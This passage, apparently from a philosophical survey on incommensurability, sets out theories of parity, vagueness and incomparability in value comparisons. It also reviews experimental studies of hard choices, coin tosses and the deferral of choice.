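The improved Separate World ranks above the original in every permissible order, so it is better. Each version ranks above the Linked World in some orders and below it in others, so each is on a par with it. The model therefore reproduces the judgments in the small improvement argument without using the idea of a difference that has size but no direction.

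Rabinowicz's account also allows for many more than four relations. Given two worlds, a reviewer can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled disposition, which Rabinowicz calls a gap. Each attitude is either permissible or not, and at least one must be permissible, which leaves 15 combinations. The four that permit both preferences count as parity, and they differ in whether they also permit indifference or a gap. In another combination, it is permissible to prefer the first world or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the second. The first world then seems to be at least as good as the second, even though it is neither better nor equally good. Rabinowicz accepts that some of the 15 may never occur.

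In this model two things are incomparable only if a gap is the only permissible attitude. Rabinowicz suggests that the most promising examples are tragic dilemmas, such as having to choose which of one's children to save. Raz uses "incomparable" much more broadly. He allows people to choose either of two incomparable careers, so Rabinowicz's model might well count those careers as on a par.

In 2022 Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz used sets of permissible orders to define how close one thing comes to being better than another without being better. If we count all the weights in the running example equally, 48% of the permissible range favours the original Separate World and 58% favours the improved version. The ignorance view treated these same figures as probabilities. A reviewer who rejects the improved version still makes no mistake.

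According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson objects that the argument for a fourth value relation would also establish a fourth preference relation. Suppose a reviewer prefers neither world to the other but is not indifferent, because a small improvement to one would not make the reviewer prefer it. The reviewer clearly prefers the Linked World to a dreadful version of the Separate World. If we improve the dreadful version little by little, it is hard to believe that one small step could take the reviewer from a preference to no attitude at all. By the chaining argument's reasoning, the reviewer must have some fourth attitude to the original pair.

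Rabinowicz could say that the reviewer has a gap, but anyone who rejects the chaining argument for preferences has little reason to accept it for values. The objection is weaker against Chang, who has already written that preferring one thing, preferring the other and being indifferent do not cover every attitude a chooser can have. If there is another attitude besides these three and a gap, Rabinowicz's table would need 31 combinations instead of 15.

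The model also does not explain why both preferences are permissible. If they are permissible because the two worlds are comparable and neither is better, then parity explains the permission, as Chang would say, so the permission cannot also explain parity. Rabinowicz's answer depends on a general theory that a thing's value consists in the attitudes we ought to have towards it. Chang notes that we might reject that theory.

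### Parity defined by what is better than what

Carlson tries to make parity less mysterious by defining it using only "better than". X is *almost better* than Y if X is not better than Y, but either everything better than X is better than Y or everything worse than Y is worse than X. A and B are then on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is better than A and almost better than B. Any of three mirror-image versions of this condition also suffices.

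The two worlds meet this condition. Raising the Separate World's connection score from 4 to about 6.33 produces a version that is clearly better than the original. This improved version ties with the Linked World at a weight of 0.4 and scores higher at every other permissible weight. Because of the tie, it is not better than the Linked World, but anything better than the improved version would be better than the Linked World too. So the original Separate World and the Linked World are on a par.

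The definition gives parity the logical features that Chang wants, but Carlson also has to show that things that satisfy it are comparable. He does this with a slightly strengthened version of the chaining argument, and he admits that if the argument fails, the case for parity may be much weaker. Someone who believes in incomparability could accept that Carlson has described a real pattern of better and worse, but say that the pairs that fit it are incomparable. Carlson claims only that *if* parity exists, this is a good definition of it.

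### Committing and drifting

The strongest practical reason to believe in parity is that it would let people facing a hard choice rationally conclude that they have most reason to choose one option. *Hard Choices* points out that people sometimes do conclude this, apparently rationally, which is difficult to explain if the options are incomparable. Raz suggests that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, your wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if wanting the pear was relevant from the start, Raz has counted it twice, once in judging the fruits incomparable and again in choosing between them, and that if it was not relevant, Raz has changed the question by bringing it in later.

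In her own explanation, Chang distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as a career paying well or an apple pie being delicious. Will-based reasons come from the person's own commitment. Suppose you can become a lawyer or a philosopher, and your given reasons for the two are on a par. You can commit to the financial security of the legal career, much as parents commit to their children's needs. The security then gives you a will-based reason to be a lawyer in addition to the given one, and you may now have most reason overall to choose law. Somebody else in the same position could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher.

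Nobody has to commit. You may instead drift into law because it is safe or pleases your parents, without committing to any of this. Drifting is also rational, because it does not go against your given reasons. But in Chang's view, people who commit, in small choices as well as large ones, help to make themselves who they are. A fashion model might commit to a hairstyle that a philosopher would drift into.

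A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because it does not depend on anyone else's acceptance. It also does not bind you in the future. If you commit to a life with George and later find that you can no longer put yourself behind his needs, the commitment ends, although you may have acquired other obligations by then, for example by marrying him.

### Whether willing can create a reason

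An obvious objection to this theory is that if the salary does not give you more reason to choose law than philosophy, deciding to treat it as a stronger reason should not make it one. Otherwise people could justify almost anything by resolving hard enough to do it.

Chang has a good answer to the second part of the objection. On her theory, will-based reasons can settle a choice only within the limits set by given reasons. A murderer cannot make murder reasonable by committing to it, because the given reasons against it are not on a par with the reasons for it. Chang thinks followers of Kant who make the will the only source of reasons have much more trouble ruling this out.

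Chang argues that if commitments of this kind change our reasons at all, they do so by creating reasons. The argument starts from the claim that such commitments essentially involve willing something to be a reason, so they are not just beliefs, desires, intentions or plans. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can make it a reason, just as stipulating what a word will mean presupposes that one can give it that meaning. One might object that a commitment only triggers a reason that was already there, as a promise does under the principle that people should keep their promises. Chang finds this highly implausible, because the corresponding principle for commitments would apply only to people who were doing something that presupposed they could create reasons.

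The comparison with stipulation leaves the conclusion conditional. A person casting a spell also presupposes that spells can work. We accept that people can stipulate the meaning of a new word because its meaning is up to them, but the objector disputes whether reasons are ever up to us. Chang adds that if all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean discovering and obeying them. This may make will-based reasons attractive, but it does not show that they exist. Someone who doubts them can still accept parity and say that when given reasons are on a par, a person may simply choose either option.

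The theory is also harder to apply to a reviewer than to someone choosing a career. A reviewer who committed to ending loneliness could tell a supporter of the Separate World that the given reasons favoured neither world, and that the commitment gave the reviewer a further reason to approve the Linked World. But that reason comes from the reviewer's will, and the people who would have to live in the Linked World may not have made the same commitment. A second reviewer could commit to individual authorship and reject the same plan. On Chang's theory neither reviewer would have made a mistake, so a committee that included both would need some other way to decide.

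## Whether every unranked pair is a case of vagueness

If the Separate World and the Linked World are on a par, neither is better, and a reviewer may approve either one. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome denies that options are ever on a par. On his view, when neither of two options seems better and they do not seem equal, it is always unsettled whether the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. A reviewer could then never truthfully say that neither world is better, only that it is unsettled which one is.

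### Soft and hard incommensurateness

Broome starts by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red at the top to bluish purple at the bottom. The colours near the top are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the bottom are definitely less red. For colours in the middle, it is hard to say which is redder, because orange and purple depart from red in different directions.

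For each colour in the range, we can ask whether it is redder than the orange and whether the orange is redder than it. Each question has a band of borderline cases. If the two bands coincide or overlap, at least one of the questions is unsettled for every difficult colour. But there might be a gap between the bands, and the colours in it would definitely be neither redder nor less red than the orange. They could not all be exactly as red as the orange, because some of them are redder than others.

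Broome calls two things "softly" incommensurate if they are borderline cases of this kind, and "hard" incommensurate if it is definite that neither is redder and that they are not equally red. The same distinction applies to "better". Incomparability and parity are both forms of hard incommensurateness, so Broome's thesis excludes them.

In the running example, the weights from 0.4 to 0.7 fit either description. If they are sharpenings of "important", it is unsettled which world is better, and the incommensurateness is soft. It is hard if all the weights are permissible, as in Rabinowicz's model, because it is then definitely true that neither world is better.

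### The collapsing principle

Broome's best-known argument against the hard kind rests on his collapsing principle. Suppose A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B fails to be better than A. According to the principle, B is then definitely better than A. The rationale is that B has the higher standing, and it would be odd if that were not enough to make it better.

Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014) sets out the argument using a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary.

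1. Suppose that some of the banking jobs are hard incommensurate with the philosophy job. They form a zone between the badly paid ones, which are worse than it, and the very well paid ones, which are better.
2. The zone surely has a blurred upper edge. For a banking job on that edge, it is unsettled whether the job is better than the philosophy job or still in the zone.
3. The philosophy job is definitely not better than the job on the edge, since that job is either in the zone or above it.
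4. By the collapsing principle, the job on the edge is definitely better than the philosophy job.
5. So it was not on a blurred edge after all, and the same reasoning applies to any other job we might put there.

We therefore have to give up either the zone or its blurred edges. If the edges were sharp, a single extra dollar could turn a banking job that is definitely not better into one that definitely is. Broome finds that implausible, so he gives up the zone.

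### Large countries and small exceptions

One of Elson's counterexamples to the principle concerns holidays. Elson prefers large countries to ones that are not, but does not otherwise care about size, so Russia's greater size does not make it a better destination than the United States. Suppose China, France and Ireland are equally good destinations in every other way. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

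Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is therefore definitely better. But France can be better than Ireland only if it is large, so France is definitely large. Similarly, France is definitely not better than China, and it is unsettled whether China is better than France, so by the same principle China is definitely better. But that can be true only if France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

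Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a general truth. He replies that the example is exceptional because, however we make "large" precise, all the large countries tie with one another and all the other countries tie with one another. He knows of no natural property that works this way. He also points out that the example contains no hard incommensurateness, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely just as good.

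A less contrived exception comes from the running example, in the version of the Separate World that ties with the Linked World at a weight of 0.4 and wins at every higher weight. The Linked World is definitely not better than this version, and this version wins on nearly every sharpening. By the collapsing principle, this version should therefore be definitely better, but the tie at 0.4 means it is not. This exception assumes that 0.4 is exactly the lowest admissible weight.

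Carlson had earlier proposed a different kind of exception. Suppose Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is better at rhetoric. If it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth. According to Elson, Broome once replied that such examples assume the kind of indefiniteness that the principle denies. Broome now calls them less watertight than Elson's examples but still effective.

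Cases like Carlson's are easy to find among futures. Two versions of the Separate World might differ only in that one keeps today's languages and the other has a single new language that serves people equally well. If it is unsettled whether continuity with the past makes a future better, the first version is definitely not worse, but it is unsettled whether it is better. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, rejects Elson's counterexamples but still finds the principle implausible.

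Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, described a weaker principle that avoids Elson's contradiction. Under the same conditions, it requires only that the second thing be definitely *either better or equally good*. France meets it, because France is better than Ireland if it counts as large and equally good if it does not. The tied version of the Separate World meets it too. But the weaker principle still excludes hard incommensurateness with blurred edges. A job on the edge of the zone is not definitely "better or equally good", because it may be in the zone, where jobs are neither.

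The weaker principle would therefore give Broome everything he wants, but he declines to use it because he sees nothing attractive in it once the original has failed. He says that Carlson agrees, while Andersson and Herlitz do not. Broome seems right, because the original principle was based on the idea that a higher standing makes a thing better, and Elson's example shows that a higher standing need not do so.

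Without some such principle, vagueness and hard incommensurateness can coexist. Rabinowicz doubts that one excludes the other and adds vagueness to a formal model that allows both. In the running example, suppose that weights from 0.45 to 0.65 are definitely permissible, and that it is unsettled whether weights a little outside that range are. Some definitely permissible weights favour one of the two original worlds and some favour the other, so the two are definitely on a par. If we lower the Separate World's autonomy score to 6.5, it wins only at weights above about 0.67. It is then definitely not better than the Linked World, but it is unsettled whether the Linked World is better or the two are on a par. Both collapsing principles rule out this pattern, although the description is coherent.

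### Coming closer to being better

Broome's other formal argument starts from an intuition about improvement. As we move through the colours towards pure red, we expect each one to come closer to being redder than the orange, even where none is definitely redder. Similarly, a slightly improved Separate World seems closer to being better than the Linked World.

Vagueness can explain this. The improved version counts as better on every sharpening on which the original does, and on some others. Broome once proposed that whenever a description fits one thing on more sharpenings in this way, it fits that thing to a greater degree. He has withdrawn this as a general rule, because colours that are all definitely red can still differ in how red they are, but he thinks it shows how vagueness can produce degrees. In a zone of hard incommensurateness, every version of the Separate World is definitely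 not better and definitely not worse, so improvements inside the zone seem to bring it no closer to being better.

Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, since someone could introduce degrees by other means. Rabinowicz's model already supplies them in almost the same way, with permissible orders of preference in place of sharpenings. The improved version ranks above the Linked World in every permissible order in which the original does, and in some others. The argument has more force against Chang, who treats parity as basic and does not define it through permissible orders.

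In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022, edited by Andersson and Herlitz), Chang questions the series of small changes that Broome's arguments depend on. An improvement in one respect can make an option worse overall, because the value of a whole is not always the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a little shared feeling might spoil the privacy that makes the Separate World attractive. Chang's own chaining argument also needs such a series, but only one has to work, whereas Broome has to assume that a suitable series exists for every unranked pair.

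Broome adds that vagueness gives a better account of certain series of choices, which Chang disputes.

### The argument from economy

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson defends Broome's conclusion without relying on the collapsing principle. Everyone already has to accept that words are vague, and Elson argues that value words must be vague too. Suppose it is stingy for a rich person to give £5 a month to charity but not for a poor person. If a merchant who gives £5 is a borderline case of "rich", the merchant is also a borderline case of "stingy". Other value words have borderline cases of their own. For example, it is hard to say whether running from one man with a shotgun is more cowardly than running from a dozen unarmed men.

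According to Elson, vagueness also explains where unranked pairs occur. In his main example, Katie is choosing between a trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Canada, and a cheaper, less exciting beach holiday in Florida. If the rate of exchange between price and adventure is vague, it may be unsettled which trip is better for her. But if Churchill cost only slightly more than Florida and was much better in every other way, it would be better for her at any reasonable rate. We should therefore expect unranked pairs mostly where each option has a substantial advantage over the other. Exact ties between such options should be very rare, because the rate and both sets of advantages would have to be precise enough to balance.

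This fits experience well, and Elson concludes that anyone who believes in parity or incomparability must explain why we need a further phenomenon that occurs only in comparisons of value. Chang might deny that parity occurs only there. She suggests that a bicycle and a length of timber may be on a par in bulkiness, which is not a value, though she calls such claims controversial.

Elson considers three responses: an opponent could deny that value words are vague in the right way, accept that both phenomena occur but say that we cannot tell them apart, or find something about unranked pairs that vagueness cannot explain. Elson sets the second aside because no evidence could support it. But if no evidence can distinguish the two phenomena, none can show that only vagueness occurs either, and the case for Elson's view then rests on simplicity. Simplicity is a reason to start with vagueness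 and ask opponents for evidence, but a weak reason to be confident that every unranked pair is a borderline case.

### Declaring a winner

Chang offers evidence of the third sort. Suppose the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of "bald". Chang thinks that if somebody arbitrarily decides to count him as bald, that settles the question. Now suppose you cannot rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design. If you arbitrarily declare that banking is better, the question of how the careers compare is still open. Chang calls what is left unsettled "resolutional remainder" and concludes that hard comparisons are not cases of vagueness.

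In her view, vagueness matters when we have to draw a line through a series of very similar things. If we add perfume to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, it will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and the point where we say this happens is arbitrary. Someone comparing two very different careers is not drawing such a line.

A natural reply is that the careers matter to us and the baldness does not. Elson reports a similar suggestion from Constantinescu, that applying a vague word seems less arbitrary when we care more about the result. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Hardly anything depends on the judgment, but if the teacher arbitrarily declares Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's, the question of how the paintings compare is still open.

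Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016), argues that vagueness leaves a remainder too, which becomes apparent when the stakes are high. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble her body and mind so much that it is unsettled whether the person who comes out, Omega, will be her. Before she goes in, she gets a holiday, and in return either Omega or a stranger called Beta must later do forced labour. Alpha has to choose which of them does it, and Beta would have much less work to do. Omega should do the labour if she is Alpha, because she will have had the holiday, but otherwise Beta should, because Beta would suffer less.

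Alpha does not have to weigh one value against another, since the only open question is whether she and Omega are the same person. Yet tossing a coin would seem callous, and Alpha could reasonably keep wondering whether she had done the right thing. Williams explains that if she judges arbitrarily, she must think that someone who reached the opposite judgment in the same way was wrong. She must therefore accept that her method is unreliable, which is a reason to keep reopening the question.

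Chang replies that Williams is describing side effects of the decision. The remainder Chang means is in the world, not in anyone's feelings, and the question would be just as open if the person choosing were confident and never worried about the careers. This is a fair answer to what Williams says about anxiety. But Alpha's decision does not change her relation to Omega. If it was unsettled before the decision whether they were the same person, it is still unsettled afterwards, however calm she is.

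### Whether stipulation ever closes the question

Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, argues that stipulation does not settle the question even for "bald". A borderline bald man resembles both men who are clearly bald and men who are clearly not. These resemblances are reasons for and against calling him bald, and they remain after someone declares that he is. Zeller contrasts this with a ball game whose rules do not specify whether a ball on the goal line is a goal. Nothing about the ball counts for or against calling it a goal, so a person in charge of the rules can settle the matter by deciding.

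As evidence, Zeller cites experiments in which people classified a series of colour patches between orange and yellow. People who started at the orange end tended to call a middle patch yellow, while those who started at the yellow end tended to say it was not. Zeller takes this as a sign that people respond to competing similarities rather than choosing freely. The experiments make it less plausible that borderline cases give us no basis for judgment, though they do not directly test whether a stipulation can close a question.

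Magnell, in *Vague Disagreements*, argues more generally that people who explain unranked pairs by vagueness need not accept that stipulation always removes vagueness. For example, if "dead" is vague in cases of brain death, choosing a boundary did not settle the question, since the dispute continued after the Harvard committee had chosen a criterion.

Chang could reply that this shows the dispute about death was never about vagueness. She does argue that if stipulation cannot resolve vagueness in matters of value, then either it is a new phenomenon and not what philosophers have understood as vagueness, or vagueness adds nothing to the explanation. But that makes it part of the meaning of "vagueness" that stipulation can resolve it, and Schoenfield's argument gives us a reason not to define it that way. There seems to be no exact day on which abortion stops being permissible, yet if a survey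 of usage cannot settle whether an abortion is permissible, neither can a decision to use the word "permissible" differently.

Elson disputes the other half of the contrast, arguing that hard comparisons require arbitrary choices too. Suppose two admissions officers have one place left. One candidate has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. If the officers are told to admit the best candidates, they face a hard comparison. If they are told to admit the candidate with higher scores unless that person has done "substantially" less volunteering, the difficulty is that "substantially" is vague. In Elson's view, the officers have to choose arbitrarily in both cases.

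He also asks what people could still disagree about once they recognise that a comparison is hard. Chang had written that Jack and Jill have a real disagreement if Jack classifies Mozart as more creative than Michelangelo and Jill does the opposite. But if both accept that neither artist is more creative, it is difficult to see what is left to argue about.

This is a problem for Chang's own explanation of the remainder. Chang holds that declaring banking the better career leaves the question open because the two careers are really on a par. That explains why the declaration fails. But someone who knew the careers were on a par would already know how they compare, and would only have to decide what to do. The question stays open for people who don't know the answer, and it would stay open for them in the same way if one career were better and they didn't know which. Chang relies on her separate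 arguments against ignorance to rule out that possibility.

### What both views can explain

Neither side has an observation that the other cannot accommodate.

| Observation | If it is unsettled which option is better | If definitely neither is better and they are not equal |
|---|---|---|
| A small improvement does not decide the matter. | It changes the winner on only a few sharpenings. | The improved option is still not better than the other. |
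| A large enough improvement often does. | The improved option wins on every sharpening. | The improved option is better. |
| It happens mostly when each option has a large advantage. | The rate of exchange is vague. | More than one rate is permissible, or there is none. |
| The improved option seems closer to being better. | It wins on more sharpenings. | It comes first in more of the permissible orders. |
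| Declaring a winner leaves the question open. | The declaration does not change how the options compare. | The declaration is false. |

Only the entry about declaring a winner separates different versions of the vagueness view. If the vagueness were just loose wording, a reviewer could remove it by announcing what "better" means. Chang is right that nobody would accept this as a way of finding out which world is better. Her argument counts against treating the comparison as a matter of wording, but not against vagueness in the values themselves. Among the arguments for vagueness, Broome's formal ones no longer exclude parity or incomparability, and Elson's leaves vagueness as the simpler hypothesis.

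The two views differ about what a reviewer may do. If the worlds are on a par, it is definitely permissible to approve either one. If it is unsettled which is better, Broome holds that neither choice is definitely permissible, because on some sharpenings the reviewer would be approving the worse world. Williams softens this by distinguishing a second, "weak" kind of permission, which covers any act that is not definitely wrong, since anyone who condemned such an act would have to take a side on an unsettled matter.

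Williams also thinks people should avoid relying on weak permission when they can. If Alpha could do the labour herself before entering the machine, she plainly should, because it would then be definite that the person who had the holiday had also done the labour. A reviewer who thinks it is unsettled which world is better therefore has a reason to ask the planner for a third plan that is definitely acceptable. If the worlds are on a par, the reviewer has no such reason, because both are already definitely acceptable.

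## Tests for telling the kinds apart, and how people respond to them

If a reviewer cannot rank the Separate World and the Linked World, what they should do depends on the reason. The four possible reasons feel alike, so the reviewer cannot tell them apart by introspection, but they can change something about the choice and see whether they still hesitate.

Reviewers who cannot rank two worlds could look for more information, or ask the planner for a version of one world that is slightly better, or much better. They could set a boundary, for example by declaring that autonomy has a weight of 0.6, and ask themselves whether this answers the question of which world is better. They could also consider tossing a coin, or put the plans away and compare them again a few months later.

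| Test | Equally good | Ignorance | Vagueness | Incomparability | Parity | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add information | Still equal | Ends the hesitation, if it is the missing information | Hesitation remains | Hesitation remains | Hesitation remains | Vagueness, incomparability, parity |
| Small improvement | Decides it | Usually does not decide it | Usually does not decide it | Does not decide it | Does not decide it | All except equality |
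| Large improvement | Decides it | Decides it | Decides it | May not decide it | Decides it | All except incomparability |
| Stipulate a boundary | Nothing to settle | Question stays open | Closes it if only the wording is vague | Question stays open | Question stays open | Ignorance, incomparability, parity |
| Offer a coin toss | Acceptable | Premature if finding out is worth the cost | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Vagueness, incomparability, parity |
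| Ask again later | Equal again | May settle as the reviewer learns | May shift with the way of asking | "Neither" again | "Neither" again, or settled by a commitment | Ignorance and parity, if the answer settles |

Adding information gives a clear result only when it lets the reviewer rank the worlds. If they can do so after learning that friendship survives in the Linked World, they had been ignorant of something that mattered. If they still hesitate, they may be ignorant of something else, such as how much autonomy matters, which no trial measures. A reviewer may also stop hesitating because the planner recommends a world, without learning more about either one. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

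The small-improvement test rules out equality, but it does not distinguish between ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity. The reviewer can learn a little more by asking separately which world is better and which one they would approve. A reviewer who has definite credences about the correct weight should sometimes let a small improvement decide what they approve, even without knowing which world is better, as the earlier calculation with equally likely weights showed. If the worlds are on a par, the improvement need not change what the reviewer has most reason to do. But these two questions are a weak test, because a reviewer may have no definite credences, and parity permits them to approve the improved version anyway.

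### Law, art and two extra days off

Philosophers relied on their own intuitions about such cases until Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether people accepted the premises of the small improvement argument. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 compared careers at two New York law firms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then compared the options again with two extra days of holiday added to the first, and finally compared the improved option with the original.

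Of the people choosing between law firms, 92 first answered "neither", and 78 of them (85%) switched to the firm that offered the extra holiday, as people should if two options are equally good. Of those choosing between law and art, 42 first answered "neither", and 33 of them (79%) gave the same answer after the improvement. A second study used an extra dollar as the improvement, and asked 105 people to choose between a weekly evening with friends and weekly sport, and 104 to choose between two fitness clubs. Of those who were undecided, 60% in the friends-or-sport group remained undecided, while 77% in the fitness club group chose the club that came with the dollar.

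The final question tested a form of transitivity. If A+ is better than A, and B is not better than A, then A+ should be better than B. Of the 33 people still undecided between law and art, 20 (61%) broke this rule by saying that the extra holiday made a legal career better. In the second study 71% did, and only that result was significantly above chance. Breaking the rule is not necessarily a mistake, because the rule is false if options can be on a par or incomparable. These people also did not have circular preferences, which would mean preferring one thing to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

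These percentages make the pattern look more common than it was. Only 20 of the original 99 people gave all three answers that the small improvement argument needs. More than half preferred one of the careers from the start, and 13 of those who stayed undecided said a legal career with extra holiday was neither better nor worse than the same career without it. Messerli and Reuter suggest some of them may have found the improvement too small to matter, stopped paying attention, or wanted to be consistent.

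Messerli and Reuter also consider whether the participants were ignorant. Careers are hard to predict, but most people know what seeing friends or doing sport is like, and the studies of these two kinds of choice gave similar results, so uncertainty about the facts seems a poor explanation. Participants might instead have been unsure of their own preferences, but Messerli and Reuter find it implausible that most would still be unsure after the improvement.

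This last reply is not convincing. Two days of holiday are trivial next to the differences between law and art, so someone who was unsure about the careers should still be unsure once the holiday is added. The participants also had no "I don't know" option, so anyone who did not know probably ticked "neither". Messerli and Reuter say their data seem to refute Regan, who thinks one of the three standard relations always holds. But Regan's view is about how the options compare, and people who could not tell how they compare would have given much the same answers.

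### How many days off would it take?

Messerli and Reuter also tried to make incomparability measurable. They reasoned that if two careers are strictly incomparable, no amount of extra holiday can make one career better than the other. People may still choose the career with 20 extra days, but only because they want the holiday. Those who value holidays more should then ask for fewer extra days, which would produce a negative correlation. If the careers are roughly comparable, Messerli and Reuter expect little or no correlation, because the number of days would mainly reflect how imprecise the comparison is.

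Messerli and Reuter asked 155 people to compare a career in law with one in architecture, and 71 answered "neither". These 71 then said how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, would persuade them to choose one of the careers, and rated how important holidays were to them. On average they asked for about nine days. The number of days did not correlate significantly with the importance ratings (−0.07). Messerli and Reuter conclude that theories of parity or rough equality fit the results better than strict incomparability does, though they note that they tested only one pair of careers and that other pairs may be incomparable.

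The result is weaker than it looks because, with 71 people, a measured correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.30 to 0.17. The scale also had no option for saying that no number of days would be enough.

A more basic problem is that parity also seems to predict a negative correlation. Suppose a legal career has to gain 12 units of value before it is better than architecture. Someone who gets one unit from each day off needs 12 days, and someone who gets two needs six. The same holds if people are ignorant or the comparison is vague. So the missing correlation is a puzzle for all these views, and may only mean that people found it hard to put a number on their answer.

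A better test would improve an option where it is weakest. Suppose the planner raises the Separate World's connection score from 4 in small steps. At 9, it matches the Linked World in connection and is still ahead in autonomy, so it is better even if nobody can weigh the two goods against each other. But if weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are reasonable, a reviewer who weighs them should prefer the Separate World once its score passes 6.33. A reviewer who chose it at 7 would be accepting that a large lead in autonomy can make up for a deficit in connection.

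An early verdict would therefore count against the view that the two goods can never be traded off. A more moderate believer in incomparability could accept the verdict and say that lopsided versions are comparable but the original pair is not. The test would not distinguish between ignorance, vagueness and parity, since all three predict an early verdict.

### Whether a coin toss seems wrong

Many people would be appalled if a reviewer tossed a coin to choose between the two worlds, which may seem to suggest that the worlds are not equally good. The philosopher Peter Schaber claimed in 1994 that people would toss a coin without hesitation between two equally valuable options, but would find this inappropriate if the options were only roughly equal. Chang makes a similar claim about what people *should* do, arguing that a coin toss is not an appropriate way to settle a hard choice between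 careers, which calls for a commitment.

In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli 2017), 146 people each named two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which seemed better to them. They were then offered a 5% discount on one option. If the discount decided the choice, Reuter and Messerli treated the original options as equally good. If it did not, they counted the choice as hard. They also asked whether it would have been appropriate to make the original choice by flipping a coin.

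| Choice | Said yes, equally good options | Said yes, hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Two events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Two courses of study | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

None of the differences between the columns was significant, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Asking about the coin before the discount did not change this result. The importance of the choice did matter in another study, in which people named two foreign countries to live in. Of those who imagined living there for one year, 75% thought a coin toss appropriate, compared with 50% of those who imagined staying for 25 years.

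Schaber's claim about what people think therefore looks wrong. Reuter and Messerli accept that their data cannot refute Chang's claim about what people should do, but they suggest that the need to identify with a decision depends more on its importance than on whether it is hard. If so, a reviewer's discomfort about tossing a coin is weak evidence of how the two worlds compare. The reviewer would probably feel uncomfortable even if the worlds were exactly equal, because so much is at stake.

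Importance also affected the results of the small improvement test. Among people who were still undecided after the discount, only 6 of 21 then said that a discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price, compared with 17 of 29 for courses of study. With countries, the improvement was an extra dollar a week, and 33% said the improved option was better for one year, compared with 52% for 25 years. This difference was just short of statistical significance.

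When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only whether a discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price, between 85% and 91% said it was. They suggest that people who have just dismissed a discount as too small to settle a hard choice keep ignoring it, much as a teacher who gives only whole grades may treat a good B and a weak B alike. A reviewer who runs these tests should therefore compare the improved world with its original version before thinking about the other world.

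### Paying to put off a choice

Economists have tried to separate indifference from the lack of a preference by giving people alternatives to choosing. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a lottery and a sum of cash. They could commit to a slightly better version of the lottery, commit to slightly more cash, or give up these bonuses and decide between the original lottery and cash a week later. Anyone who prefers one option should commit to the improved version of it, and anyone who is indifferent should commit to either improved version. People who turned down both bonuses therefore seemed neither to have a preference nor to be indifferent. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But some people may have waited because they expected to understand their wishes better in a week, which would be ordinary ignorance.

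In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both with the same two possible payouts, or leave the choice to a randomising device. If the known odds improve from one choice to the next, a person with complete preferences should be exactly indifferent at most once. About half of the participants used the device more than once.

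In a follow-up experiment, about half of those who repeatedly chose to randomise were never willing to pay a small amount to do so, which fits the view that they had no preference. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* uses an experiment to separate the competing explanations of why people mix options, and finds that incomplete preferences account for only a small share of cases. Most cases fit the hypothesis that choice itself has a random element.

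*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary goods instead of lotteries. In two experiments, participants saw every possible menu of two to five headsets. Some had to choose a headset each time, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". People who deferred stood to lose £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Of the 154 people in the analysis who were free to defer, 54 did so at least once, and those 54 deferred at nearly half of the menus.

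Being free to defer seems to have made people's actual choices more consistent. Among those who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves by, for example, choosing headset A over B on one menu and B over A on another, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference came mainly from people who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, of whom 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Decisive people were about equally consistent either way. In a third experiment, which used lotteries, people who could defer and people who had to choose did not differ significantly overall.

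The two headset experiments also bear on whether people wanted more information. In the first, people knew they could try on the headsets before their final choice, and in the second they could not. They deferred about as often in both, which suggests that most of those who deferred in the first experiment were not paying for a trial. However, deferring was cheaper in the second experiment.

Deferral can have other causes too. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when a menu contained only one headset, so difficulty comparing headsets cannot explain those deferrals. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis and acknowledged that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

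### Asking people directly

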